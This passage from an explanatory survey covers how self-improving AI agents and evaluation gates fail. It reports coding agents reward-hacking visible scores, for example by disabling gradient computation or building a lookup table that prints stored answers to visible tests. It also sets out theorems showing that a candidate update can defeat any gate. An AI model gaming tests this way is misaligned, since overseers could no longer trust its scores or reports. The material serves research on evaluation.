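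Yang and colleagues then left out a random part of the criteria at each training step so that the model could not rely on any one of them. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 16.4 points from its peak with about half of the criteria left out, compared with 21.5 points without this change. The stronger judge is also a language model, so its score is only an estimate of true quality.

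### Coding agents and the tests they can see

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights a little at a time, whereas an agent that edits code can introduce an exploit in a single step. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) at Weco AI, a company that builds research agents, measured how often this happens. They gave agents code to improve over 100 steps and showed them one score while hiding a more realistic one.

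The study covered two kinds of work. In 43 tasks from Kernel-Bench, the agent had to speed up a GPU kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip. The visible score was the kernel's speed on its own, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole model that used it. The other ten tasks, from ALE-Bench, were hard scheduling and packing problems from programming contests. The agent saw its score on a few test cases, and the hidden score used the full set.

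A result counted as reward hacking if the visible score improved and the hidden one did not. This happened in 73.8% of the kernel optimisations and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench ones. Some kernels were faster because the agent had turned off gradient calculation, which a model needs in order to learn. Others worked only for a narrow range of input sizes.

The problem grew as the agents took more steps. On the kernel tasks, the figure rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Zhao and colleagues describe it as the gap between the agents' success rates on the visible score and on the real one, which may be why it ends below 73.8%. They suggest that agents find most of the honest improvements in the early steps and increasingly find exploits in later ones.

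Without any countermeasure, all three models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5) had high rates on the kernel tasks, from 70.5% to 84.0%. In the other four of the five agent configurations, the agent reviewed its own progress for signs of cheating. On kernels, reviewing after every visible gain cut the average rate from 78.5% to 59.1%. Reviewing after a random 15% of steps had a similar effect, but reviewing after 10% or 20% of steps had no effect, which suggests that chance played a part. On ALE-Bench, reviewing after every gain raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%.

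"Hacking" is a harsh word for some of these cases. If a kernel takes up 1% of training time and the agent makes it twice as fast, training speeds up by only about 0.5%, which measurement noise can easily hide. The improvement is legitimate but doesn't matter much. A loop that selects on the visible score would still record a large gain, so the number is a fair measure of how badly that score can mislead. Despite the study's title, the agents were improving a piece of code, not themselves.

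### SpecBench

Zhao and colleagues' next study, *SpecBench*, tests whether agents that pass all the visible tests have built working software. It has 30 tasks, from a JSON parser (about 1,500 lines in the reference solution) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). The agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests that each check one feature. The hidden tests combine those features. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, and a hidden test may require all three in one query. The hidden tests check nothing that the specification doesn't already require, and the reference solutions pass all the tests. The gap is the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate.

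Agents nearly always did very well on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had average gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points between visible and hidden scores under three different search methods. Larger projects allowed larger gaps. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gap. More search didn't reliably close the gap, and sometimes widened it.

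In the worst example, an agent had to write a C compiler. One version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The same search also found a 2,900-line table that recognised the visible test programs and printed stored answers. The search selected this table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

Such tricks were rare. Far more often, agents wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces didn't work together. For this reason, one database passed all its visible tests but only 35% of its hidden ones. This looks more like a lack of skill than an exploit, especially since weaker models had larger gaps between their visible and hidden scores. A developer who sees only the visible tests would find either problem equally hard to notice.

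Adding more tests, the obvious remedy, gave mixed results. Visible tests that combined features cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9 but widened it by 25 points on the C compiler. The database task has only 11 hidden tests, each worth about nine points, so the improvement amounts to about three tests.

People who supervise an agent can miss the same kind of gap. Under human guidance, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler that passes a standard suite of more than 900 test programs. On SpecBench's compiler task, the compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Most of the failures involved programs with errors that a compiler should reject, such as a variable defined twice. Nobody had noticed the problem because the standard suite contained only valid programs.

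Evidence from Cursor, which makes a coding tool, seems to contradict the finding that stronger models have smaller gaps. Cursor ran SWE-Bench Pro again after closing off ways that answers could leak to the agent. Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point, but the newer Opus 4.8 Max lost 14.1 points and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 lost 20.7. The two results may both be right, because a stronger model is more likely to build a database that works as a whole and may also be better at finding leaked answers.

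### When agents rewrite agents

The same thing can happen when a loop edits the agent's own harness. *AGL-SKILL* (2026) describes coding agents that optimise other agents. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, almost every run replaced the language model with a fixed program that chose the moves. The score went up, but the finished "agent" never called a model and was just a program for playing ALFWorld.

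An agent's score can also rise while its ability falls. *Elicitation or Expansion* (2026) compares how often an agent solves a task on the first try with how often it succeeds at least once in many tries. Harness optimisation raised the first-try rate but left the agent less able to solve harder problems. In one case, an optimised harness for classifying text did slightly better than the original on the first try on two new datasets, but worse on every new dataset when each agent had 64 tries.

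Some gains do carry over to other tasks. *RRSI* (2026) reports that ordinary harness evolution overfits the tasks it uses for scoring, and proposes a method that favors more general edits. Harnesses evolved with this method gained up to 6.0 points on the scoring tasks and up to 4.3 on different kinds of benchmark, and they improved on all six held-out sets.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from the same company as SpecBench, reports the most encouraging result. In its system, AIDE², a research agent improves code for tasks such as training machine learning models, and a second agent rewrites the research agent. The research agent sees only a visible score, but the system keeps a rewrite only if the resulting solutions do better on hidden data. In eight days the system accepted seven of 99 rewrites, and the score on hidden data rose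 from 0.703 to 0.778.

The researchers then tested three agents from this lineage on 38 pairs of a GPU kernel and a model that used it, none of which had been part of the loop. The first agent reward-hacked on 55% of the pairs, the version from step 47 on 39%, and the final version on 32%. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years did so on 39%. The loop never measured reward hacking, so it had not selected directly for this decline.

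This shows that self-improvement doesn't have to make agents more prone to hacking. But the loop selected agents using a hidden grade that rewards solutions that hold up on new data, so agents that relied on exploits were already at a disadvantage. The result is much weaker evidence about loops that select on a score the agent can see. Such a loop would have accepted about a quarter of the graded rewrites that this one rejected, because they had beaten the current best agent on the visible score.

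The numbers are also small. The fall from 55% to 32% is from 21 combinations to 12, and the final agent beat the human-made one by only three combinations. Srikanth and colleagues give no error bars for these rates, and all three agents come from a single run. The rates cannot be compared with the 73.8% in the earlier study because the definition of hacking is different. Here a kernel counted as hacking only if it was more than 2% faster on its own and then either lost over half of its speedup in training or crashed. The agents also had only 20 steps, and in the earlier study hacking became more common with more steps.

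The cause of the decline is unclear. The final agent's prompts include a reminder that hidden data will decide the score and that general solutions are better. That reminder alone might have lowered the rate. The agent had also gained a rule meant to stop it from choosing solutions that scored well by luck, but when the researchers replayed the rule on held-out runs, it never changed the choice.

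The agent that does the rewriting sees the hidden grades, so the loop could still have overfitted to them. To check, the researchers tested the agents on four outside benchmarks. The final agent beat the first one on all four and matched or beat the human-made agent. On ALE-Bench, for instance, it scored 1,790, against 1,536 for the first agent and 1,511 for the human-made one.

These benchmarks also don't measure how good a successor a self-improving agent can produce. As *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* notes, this becomes visible only over a long horizon. Srikanth and colleagues tried to test it by letting the version from step 47 do the rewriting in place of the human-made agent. After three runs of 50 steps each, the average grades were 0.780 with the evolved agent and 0.782 with the human-made one, but the runs varied too much to show whether either was better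 at rewriting.

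## Could a test written in advance ever be good enough?

Each failure so far came from a weakness in a particular test, but Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no test, however carefully designed, can be reliable for every possible agent. They also prove that a reliable test is possible if it limits how long agents may run. But even that test can approve a series of updates that each make the agent worse.

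### The agent as a program

In this model, an agent is a program. Its weights and code form a finite string of bits, so updating the agent means replacing one program, $p$, with another, $q$. The true score $J(p)$ measures how well the program does what people want. It may be impossible to calculate, because a program can run for any length of time and no general method can determine in advance whether it will ever stop.

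A gate is a procedure that accepts or rejects an update, such as a test suite, a reward model or a judge. Moser and colleagues write it as $V(p, q)$, which equals 1 if the gate accepts $q$ as a replacement for $p$ and 0 if it does not. The gate must always finish and give an answer. Ideally it would have two properties:

- It is sound if it accepts only real improvements, so that $V(p,q) = 1$ implies $J(q) > J(p)$.
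- It is complete if it accepts every real improvement, so that $J(q) > J(p)$ implies $V(p,q) = 1$.

Theorem 1 shows that no gate can be both sound and complete. Either property is easy to get alone, since a gate can be sound by rejecting every update or complete by accepting every update.

### A candidate that does the opposite

The proof needs only a very simple score. A program scores 1 if, given the input 0, it stops and outputs 1. Otherwise it scores 0. Suppose that somebody has a gate that is both sound and complete, and that the current agent $p$ always outputs 0, so $J(p) = 0$. The proposed update $q$ works like this:

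1. It runs the gate on the pair $(p, q)$ to find out whether the gate would accept $q$ itself.
2. If the gate would accept it, $q$ outputs 0.
3. If the gate would reject it, $q$ outputs 1.

The gate always finishes, so $q$ does too. If the gate accepts $q$, then $q$ outputs 0 and is no better than $p$, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects $q$, then $q$ outputs 1 and is a real improvement, so the gate is not complete. The gate must either accept or reject $q$, so no gate that always finishes can be both sound and complete.

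The odd step is the first one, where $q$ needs its own code in order to ask about itself. Kleene's recursion theorem, a classical result about computation, guarantees that such programs exist. If $\varphi_e$ stands for what program $e$ computes, then for any mechanical way $f$ of turning one program into another, there is some program $e$ with

$$\varphi_e = \varphi_{f(e)}.$$

Here $f$ takes a program $e$ and returns the program "run $V(p, e)$ and output the opposite". The theorem gives a program $q$ that behaves exactly like $f(q)$.

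A richer score, such as a success rate over many tasks or an average reward in a simulated environment, doesn't help. The argument works for any score that depends only on what a program computes, as long as one possible program scores higher than another.

Real agents rarely have a copy of the gate. Moser and colleagues point out that an agent can still learn about it by asking the reviewer beforehand, seeing which earlier updates passed, or reading the reviewer's comments. They see the program $q$ as the formal counterpart of reward hacking. The match is loose, though, because $q$ has access to the gate's exact decision. An agent that has to guess will sometimes be wrong, and then the proof no longer applies to it.

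### Searching, chance and secrecy

Theorem 2 shows that the problem remains even if a gate doesn't have to judge every candidate. No search procedure can always return an improvement from a list that contains one, even if it can read the code that generates the list. The first proposal can be a program that does badly if the search picks it and well if it doesn't, and all the others can be copies of the current agent. The search then either picks a program that does badly or misses the only improvement on the list.

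Proposition 1 rules out gates that flip coins and are correct with probability at least two-thirds on every pair of programs. Such a gate always finishes, whatever the coins show, so a computer could run it on every possible sequence of flips and calculate the exact chance of acceptance. Accepting whenever that chance is at least one half would give a sound and complete gate without randomness, which Theorem 1 rules out.

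Keeping the gate secret makes it harder for an agent to construct the candidate that defeats it, but that candidate still exists, so the guarantee is false.

Theorem 1 also applies to gates that change over time. Moser and colleagues note that a gate with a memory is, at any given moment, another gate that some candidate defeats. So the theorem gives no reason to prefer an evolving test to a fixed one. The theorem does not cover gates that consult a person, because a person is not a program of the required kind, but that doesn't show that people judge updates reliably.

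A designer can also settle for a gate that is only sound, meaning that it accepts only real improvements but may miss some. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does this by accepting a rewrite only when it can prove that the rewrite helps. Moser and colleagues show that, for their simple score, any such gate misses infinitely many real improvements. To prove that $q$ beats $p$, the machine must prove that $p$ never outputs 1, but $p$ may run forever without there being any proof that it does.

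### What a time limit restores

In practice every test has a time limit. Theorem 3 adds one to the model, so a program scores only if it outputs 1 within $T$ steps. The theorem also limits the number of proposals and the time for generating each one. The gate can then run each candidate up to the time limit and return the first one that scores higher than the current agent. Any candidate it returns is better on the time-limited score, and if any proposal is better, the gate finds one.

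The trick from Theorem 1 now fails because it takes too long. Suppose the gate allows each of 20 candidates one hour. Running the gate can take up to 20 hours, so a candidate that has to run it first cannot answer within its own hour, and it scores 0. The time limits can change from round to round, as long as the gate can calculate them before it starts.

Theorems 1 to 3 are also proved in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. However, Theorem 3 guarantees a gain on the time-limited score $J_T$, which is a proxy for $J$.

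### Five approved updates that halve the quality

Proposition 2 shows how much that difference can matter over several rounds. In its example, an agent has ten tasks, each with a one-hour time limit. The true score counts the tasks the agent eventually solves, and the time-limited score counts those it solves within the hour. The first version of the agent solves all ten but takes slightly more than an hour on each. Each update then brings one slow solution within the hour and replaces another with a wrong answer.

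| Version | Quick and correct | Slow and correct | Wrong | Time-limited score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate from Theorem 3 accepts all five updates because each one raises the time-limited score by a point, but the true score falls from 10 to 5. The example involves no attempt to deceive the gate. An update that made one solution quicker and broke nothing would also have raised the time-limited score by a point, so the gate would not favor it.

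In the reward hacking by coding agents, the visible score made the work look better than it was. Here the test initially underrates the agent by ten points, and the error shrinks to zero as the agent gets worse. Someone who checked only the score's accuracy would think the test was improving.

In this example, the true score can't be lower than the time-limited one, because every task the agent solves within an hour counts toward both. If the loop went on to reach a time-limited score of 9, the true score would be at least 9. Real tests often lack this guarantee because their graders also accept wrong answers.

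Moser and colleagues suggest using a short time limit in each round and occasionally checking with a longer one. In this example, a two-hour limit would expose the damage after the first update, because the agent would solve nine tasks instead of ten. But the same construction works for any limit, so the longer check would also miss damage that appears only beyond its own limit. It is an open question how fast the damage can grow when the agent adapts to the schedule of checks.

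### How far do these results reach?

The impossibility results are about the worst case. They show that every gate fails on some candidate, but that candidate might be one nobody would build. A gate could be right about every update a real loop proposes and still not be sound and complete in the sense of Theorem 1. Moser and colleagues say that their theorems do not rule out self-improvement or useful gates for restricted settings. We also can't infer from the theorems how often real loops go wrong.

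Moser and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 1 is also close to an older result. Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, is about properties of what programs compute. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no program can decide, for every program, whether it has the property. Once the current agent is fixed, "better than this agent" is such a property. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) notes that Rice's theorem does not rule out deciding particular cases. Moser and colleagues mainly add the explicit candidate that defeats the gate, the extension to searching, and the example of approved updates that do harm.

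*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) had already raised Rice's theorem as an obstacle to self-improving systems that search through arbitrary programs and then test them. According to the paper, programs written with a specific goal in mind avoid this obstacle, but it is still hard to tell whether a change is an improvement, since every change gains something in one area and loses something in another.

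Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) argue from the same theorem, in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, that nobody can check an arbitrary AI model for good behavior, but that engineers could build systems only from operations they have already proved safe and require those systems to stop. This works in principle, but nobody makes language models this way yet.

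*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) deals with chance rather than worst cases. It studies gates that classify changes as safe or unsafe when the two kinds look partly alike. If safe and unsafe changes lie one standard deviation apart on the gate's measure, a gate strict enough to accept, on average, only one unsafe change per million will also accept only about 87 safe changes per million. A gate that requires a proof of safety, and can find one for half of the safe changes, would accept 500,000 per million. In a test on GPT-2, a small language model, a proof-based gate accepted about 35% of the safe changes, though its guarantee relied on an estimated constant. Its proofs cover only safety, so a second gate would still have to check whether a change helps.

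Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) report a more encouraging result in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. They assume that all examples come from one unchanging source and that the agent has not trained on the validation examples. They also require each edited version to beat the old one by a set margin, and they cap the agent's complexity. Under those conditions, the agent's error on new examples falls with each accepted edit. So a fixed test can be good enough if the source of examples doesn't change and the test data stays fresh. However, most self-improving agents reuse their tasks, and the guarantee assumes that the error measure is the right one.

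### When the checker is the goal

For some goals, passing the check is the same as succeeding. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which Alpöge found with the company's model Claude, is about 17 million lines of Lean, too long for any person to read in full. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the kernel, a small piece of code that applies the basic rules of logic, does the checking. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

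A search for such a proof can optimise against the kernel without limit, since a proof that passes is what mathematicians wanted. A kernel that changed to suit the prover would be worthless. Theorem 1 poses no problem here because the kernel only has to check a finite list of steps and doesn't have to predict what a program will do.

Even so, someone has to check that the formal statement is the right one. According to TecnoAndroid's *Ipotesi di Riemann, la dimostrazione con Claude passa i test Lean*, experts checked that the statement in the code matched the Riemann hypothesis as mathematicians understand it. The article also cites the mathematician James Maynard's remark that establishing a theorem is different from explaining why it is true. A fixed checker is ideal for establishing a theorem but no use for explaining it.

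Software can have checkable goals too. In *Formal Verification*, the computer scientist Adam Chlipala describes CryptOpt, which searches for fast cryptographic code by making random changes to a program and keeping the fastest version. A separate checker proves that the final version computes the same function as the original. No checker can do this for every pair of programs, but Chlipala and colleagues designed this one together with the search, so that it should never reject a valid program from the search. The checker gives up the generality that Theorem 1 requires but keeps the guarantee for the programs it needs to check.

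Such a guarantee can survive self-improvement. In *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*, Chlipala considers a compiler, which translates code into a form a machine can run, and supposes it has been proved never to change what a program does. If it compiles its own source code, the new compiler behaves like the old one and is therefore also correct. The same argument applies to every later round. But the proof covers only correct output, so the compiler could still produce code whose running time reveals secret data. Chlipala warns that a proof of the wrong property may create a false sense of security.

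### Goals that a machine cannot check

Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists the conditions that make a task easy to optimise. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a computer can check a solution in seconds and check many at once, the result of the check correlates closely with the solution's quality, and the check can rank solutions by how good they are. A Sudoku meets most of these conditions, but a new diet does not, because finding out whether it is healthy takes years, even though anyone can propose one in a sentence.

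Wei's example of a system that benefits from such tasks is Google's AlphaEvolve, which searches for solutions to problems such as packing 11 hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon. It adapts completely to a single problem, which does no harm because people want only that problem solved. A computer can also grade each of a self-improving coding agent's exercises, but people want the agent to do well on work that nobody has written a test for yet. Even if the grading is perfect, 60 exercises are only a sample of that work.

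Progress has been uneven in this way. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's explanation that models improve fastest where a computer can mark the answer, while writing and consulting offer no clear score to optimise. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recently asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. So writing a good test is also hard to check, and is difficult to leave to the agent.

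### Keeping scores comparable

Fixed criteria, even flawed ones, also make agents' scores comparable. If an agent scores 60% on one set of tasks and its successor scores 50% on a harder set, the only way to find out which is better is to run both on the same tasks. A loop that keeps an archive would have to do this repeatedly. For example, the hyperagents' rule for choosing parents compares each agent with the average of the three best scores in the archive. If the tasks had become harder since those three agents earned their scores, new agents would tend to score lower, and the search would return to older agents even if the new ones were better. Retesting the archive after each change to the tasks would solve this, but at 60 tasks per agent, an archive of 100 agents would need 6,000 more runs each time.

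## Why can quality in real use fall while benchmark results stay flat?

A fixed test keeps scores comparable, but a steady score means steady quality only while the test matches the work that users bring and what they want from it. To see how the two can part, take the earlier definition of true quality and add time. In month $t$, users get an average quality of

$$J_t = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_t}\left[R_t(x, \pi_t(x))\right],$$

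where $D_t$ is the mix of tasks they bring, $\pi_t$ the agent they use, and $R_t$ their standard for good work. The test has its own tasks $\hat{D}$ and its own grader $\hat{R}$, which stay the same, so it measures

$$\hat{J}_t = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \hat{D}}\left[\hat{R}(x, \pi_t(x))\right].$$

Three things can lower quality in use while the benchmark score stays flat. The grader may ignore something users care about, so the score doesn't drop when that gets worse. The tasks, the users or the underlying model may change after the test is written. Or people may come to expect more from the same work. Each cause needs a different fix. For example, a better grader doesn't help if the test's tasks come from last year's customers.

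### What the test leaves out

In March 2026 METR published a study comparing automated scores on SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI had just stopped using, with the judgments of software maintainers. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 pull requests, or proposed code changes, that five AI models had written for 95 tasks. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written the code. Of the pull requests, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. METR included the failures to check whether the tests rejected good work.

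Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had originally accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would therefore score 50%.

On this scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24.2 points below the automated score (standard error 2.7). Without the scaling, the gap was 34.9 points. Some of the rejected patches did not fix the problem or broke other code, and others were verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

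For a self-improving agent, the differences between the models matter more than the average gap. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 tasks and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on 63 tasks, and its advantage over Opus 4 was mostly better code. A loop that ran only these tests would score the three models about equally. If it replaced one with another, or made an edit with a similar effect, code quality could drop noticeably while the score hardly moved.

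METR also found that the maintainers' acceptance rate grew 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were state of the art at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the acceptance rate grew faster than the automated score. So there is good evidence that the gap exists, but only weak evidence that it is widening.

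The study has other limits, most of which METR lists itself. It covers one harness and part of one benchmark, and its newest model is Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally have. They may also have recognized some of the human patches, which would make the models look worse by comparison. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. In the extra sample, the tests rejected a valid patch on only one of 27 tasks. OpenAI's audit found many more tests that reject correct fixes, but it looked only at tasks that a strong model kept failing.

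The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks that better prompting might solve many of the problems. A self-improving loop can write better prompts, so it could perhaps close much of the gap if its score included the maintainers' objections. A score based only on the tests would not favor prompts that address those objections.

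Combining many benchmarks doesn't necessarily fix this. The research group Epoch AI publishes an index that summarizes models' results on a range of benchmarks. It also gives models some of its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grades the results against the standard it expects of employees. The October round used six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top spot on the index, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was lower. But both averaged 65% on Epoch's own work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

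In November, by contrast, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly tied at the top of the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the real tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2 (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of the six models in that round met the employee standard.

One organization's tasks are a small sample, and if the November round was about as small as October's, a few tasks could account for much of the 17 points. The result also compares two models at one time, so it does not show a decline. But a self-improving agent that chose its underlying model by the index in November would have been as likely to pick the weaker model as the stronger one.

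The mistakes in the October round suggest what benchmarks leave out. Hong and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to run a pilot experiment on other models. Astra set their token budget (the amount of text they could produce) so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models. An agent can't make this mistake on a benchmark where somebody else has already set up the experiment. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that call for judgment, which are also harder to grade automatically.

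### When the tasks, the users or the model change

A test can be good when somebody writes it and become misleading later. The simplest way is a change in the mix of tasks. Suppose a customer-service agent handles two kinds of request, and the test reflects how common they were at launch, when 90% were familiar requests and 10% were unusual ones. A year later the company has new customers, and half of the requests are unusual. The self-improvement loop now proposes an edit that makes the agent slightly better at familiar requests and worse at unusual ones:

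| | Share of the test | Share of real use now | Success before the edit | Success after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar requests | 90% | 50% | 95% | 97% |
| Unusual requests | 10% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Score on the test | | | 91.5% | 92.3% |
| Success in real use | | | 77.5% | 73.5% |

The change in customers has already cut the success rate in real use from 91.5% to 77.5%, but the test score has not changed. The loop keeps the edit because it raises the test score by 0.8 points, but the edit lowers the success rate in real use by another four points. Every grade on the test is correct, and the only error is in how much weight each kind of request gets.

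In the talk *Malleable Evals*, Koc (2026), a researcher at the evaluation company Comet, calls this kind of problem "eval calcification". Koc adds that an agent can make its own test less representative by writing new skills for itself. If it learns to handle refunds, for example, customers will start asking for them, and a test written earlier will not include those requests. Koc gives no data, and Comet has a commercial interest in the argument, but the mechanism is plausible.

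Better evidence comes from Zara, an agent that holds live job interviews by voice and video for the recruitment firm micro1. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) examines 2,611 recorded interviews from March to August 2026, which human reviewers had scored with a nine-part rubric. Engineers change Zara, so it is not self-improving, and its quality rose over the period. But its quality also changed noticeably between releases, when the change log recorded nothing that would explain it. Possible reasons include settings that engineers change without logging, a different mix of candidates, and updates the vendor makes to the model without renaming it.

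Zhang and Esposito treat quality as something that wanders. If $\theta_t$ is the agent's reliability in week $t$, then

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + g(e_t) + \eta_t,$$

where $g(e_t)$ is the effect of the engineers' repairs and $\eta_t$ is everything that their records do not explain. This second part averages zero but has a variance of $q$ per week, so an evaluation becomes less informative as it ages. If $P_0$ is the variance of the estimate just after an evaluation, it grows to $P_0 + qs$ after $s$ weeks. The evaluation stops being useful when this uncertainty is as large as $D$, the size of a change that the firm cares about, which happens after

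$$s = \frac{D^2 - P_0}{q}$$

weeks. With made-up values of $D = 0.5$, $P_0 = 0.05$ and $q = 0.04$, that is five weeks.

Zhang and Esposito's estimate for Zara is also roughly five weeks, taking $D$ to be the largest difference they observed around a release. The estimate is imprecise because it depends on a few sudden changes, and another agent could be much more or less stable. Still, a self-improving agent that keeps an archive may compare new versions with scores from months ago. If its environment changes at anything like this rate, those scores no longer describe how the old versions would do today.

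A team that changes nothing can still end up with a different agent, because the vendor may replace the model under its harness. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites earlier researchers who gave ChatGPT the same tasks in March 2023 and again that June. On several of them its behavior had changed, although the product's name was the same. After such a change, edits that the loop chose for the old model may no longer help. Rerunning the old test would reveal this only if the test covers the affected behavior.

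### Claude Code in spring 2026

Claude Code is the best-documented case of quality falling while test results stayed steady. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about the coding agent to three changes in the product around the model, not in the model's weights.

| Change | In effect | What Anthropic's tests showed | What users experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
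| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits | A less intelligent agent |
| Clearing of old reasoning from idle sessions, with a bug | March 26 to April 10 | No problem in code reviews or automated tests | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
| Word limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | No regressions in weeks of testing, then a 3% drop on one evaluation in a broader set | Worse code |

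The first change lowered the model's default thinking effort from high to medium, because some users had waited so long for answers that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests showed a loss of intelligence, but the company judged that the shorter waits were worth it. Users soon complained that the agent felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices that people could change the setting, but most stayed on medium. Someone looking only at usage figures might have thought they were satisfied. After more complaints, Anthropic went back to high effort. The tests had measured the right things, but the company gave speed more weight than its users did.

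The second change was meant to save money and time for users who came back to a session after more than an hour. The program was supposed to clear the model's earlier reasoning once, but a bug made it do so on every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less memory of why it had chosen its actions. The bug got through human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. Engineers needed more than a week of investigation to find and confirm the cause.

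The third change was a system prompt instruction that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in its final answers, unless a task needed more detail. Anthropic tested it for several weeks, found no regressions, and released it with a new model, Opus 4.7. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop with the instruction for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction four days after releasing it.

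Even a relevant evaluation can miss a drop of this size. If the share of tasks passed fell from 80% to 77%, each version would have to be tested on about 1,500 tasks for the drop to reach two standard errors. A drop on one evaluation among many could also be chance, but that is less likely here because the same evaluation showed the drop for two models.

The changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked inconsistent. From April 10 to April 16, none of the three changes was in effect. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its tests nor its own use of the product reproduced the problems. The company credits users' reports and reproducible examples with making it possible to find the causes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*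 describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 session files, which found that the agent had shifted from researching before it edited code to editing first. The postmortem does not confirm all of Laurenzo's claims, but the symptoms are consistent with them.

People made all three changes without a self-improving loop, so the case cannot show how often such loops make mistakes like these. But a loop can make the same sorts of change, since prompts, memory and reasoning settings are all parts of the harness. A loop that looks for cheaper agents with the same score would have accepted the word limits for the same reason Anthropic did. It would also have had no reason to run a broader set of evaluations later, because Anthropic did so only because of the complaints.

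A self-improvement loop usually starts each test task in a fresh session, so it would never trigger the bug that appears in idle sessions, however many tasks it ran. It could also make dozens of further edits on top of a harmful one, which would make the cause harder to isolate than it was with three changes.

Users might also be less likely to notice a drop in quality. InfoQ quotes a Reddit commenter who pointed out that people working with the agent see quality fall and correct it, while in automated pipelines the problem stays hidden until several tasks later. However, a self-improvement loop usually keeps a record of every version, so the harmful edit should be easy to undo once somebody identifies it.

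### When people expect more

Complaints can also increase when the agent has not changed. Chen and colleagues tested this with votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad". They used only the 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Since the models stayed the same, any change in the votes had to come from the voters, their prompts or the website.

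For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an overall average of 17.1%. In 14 pairs with many votes in both years, the share rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024, with an increase in every pair. But voters did not change their minds about which model was better, as the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024.

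Chen and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model. If a voter sees answers of quality $q_a$ and $q_b$ and accepts only answers that reach a threshold $r$, the voter rejects both when

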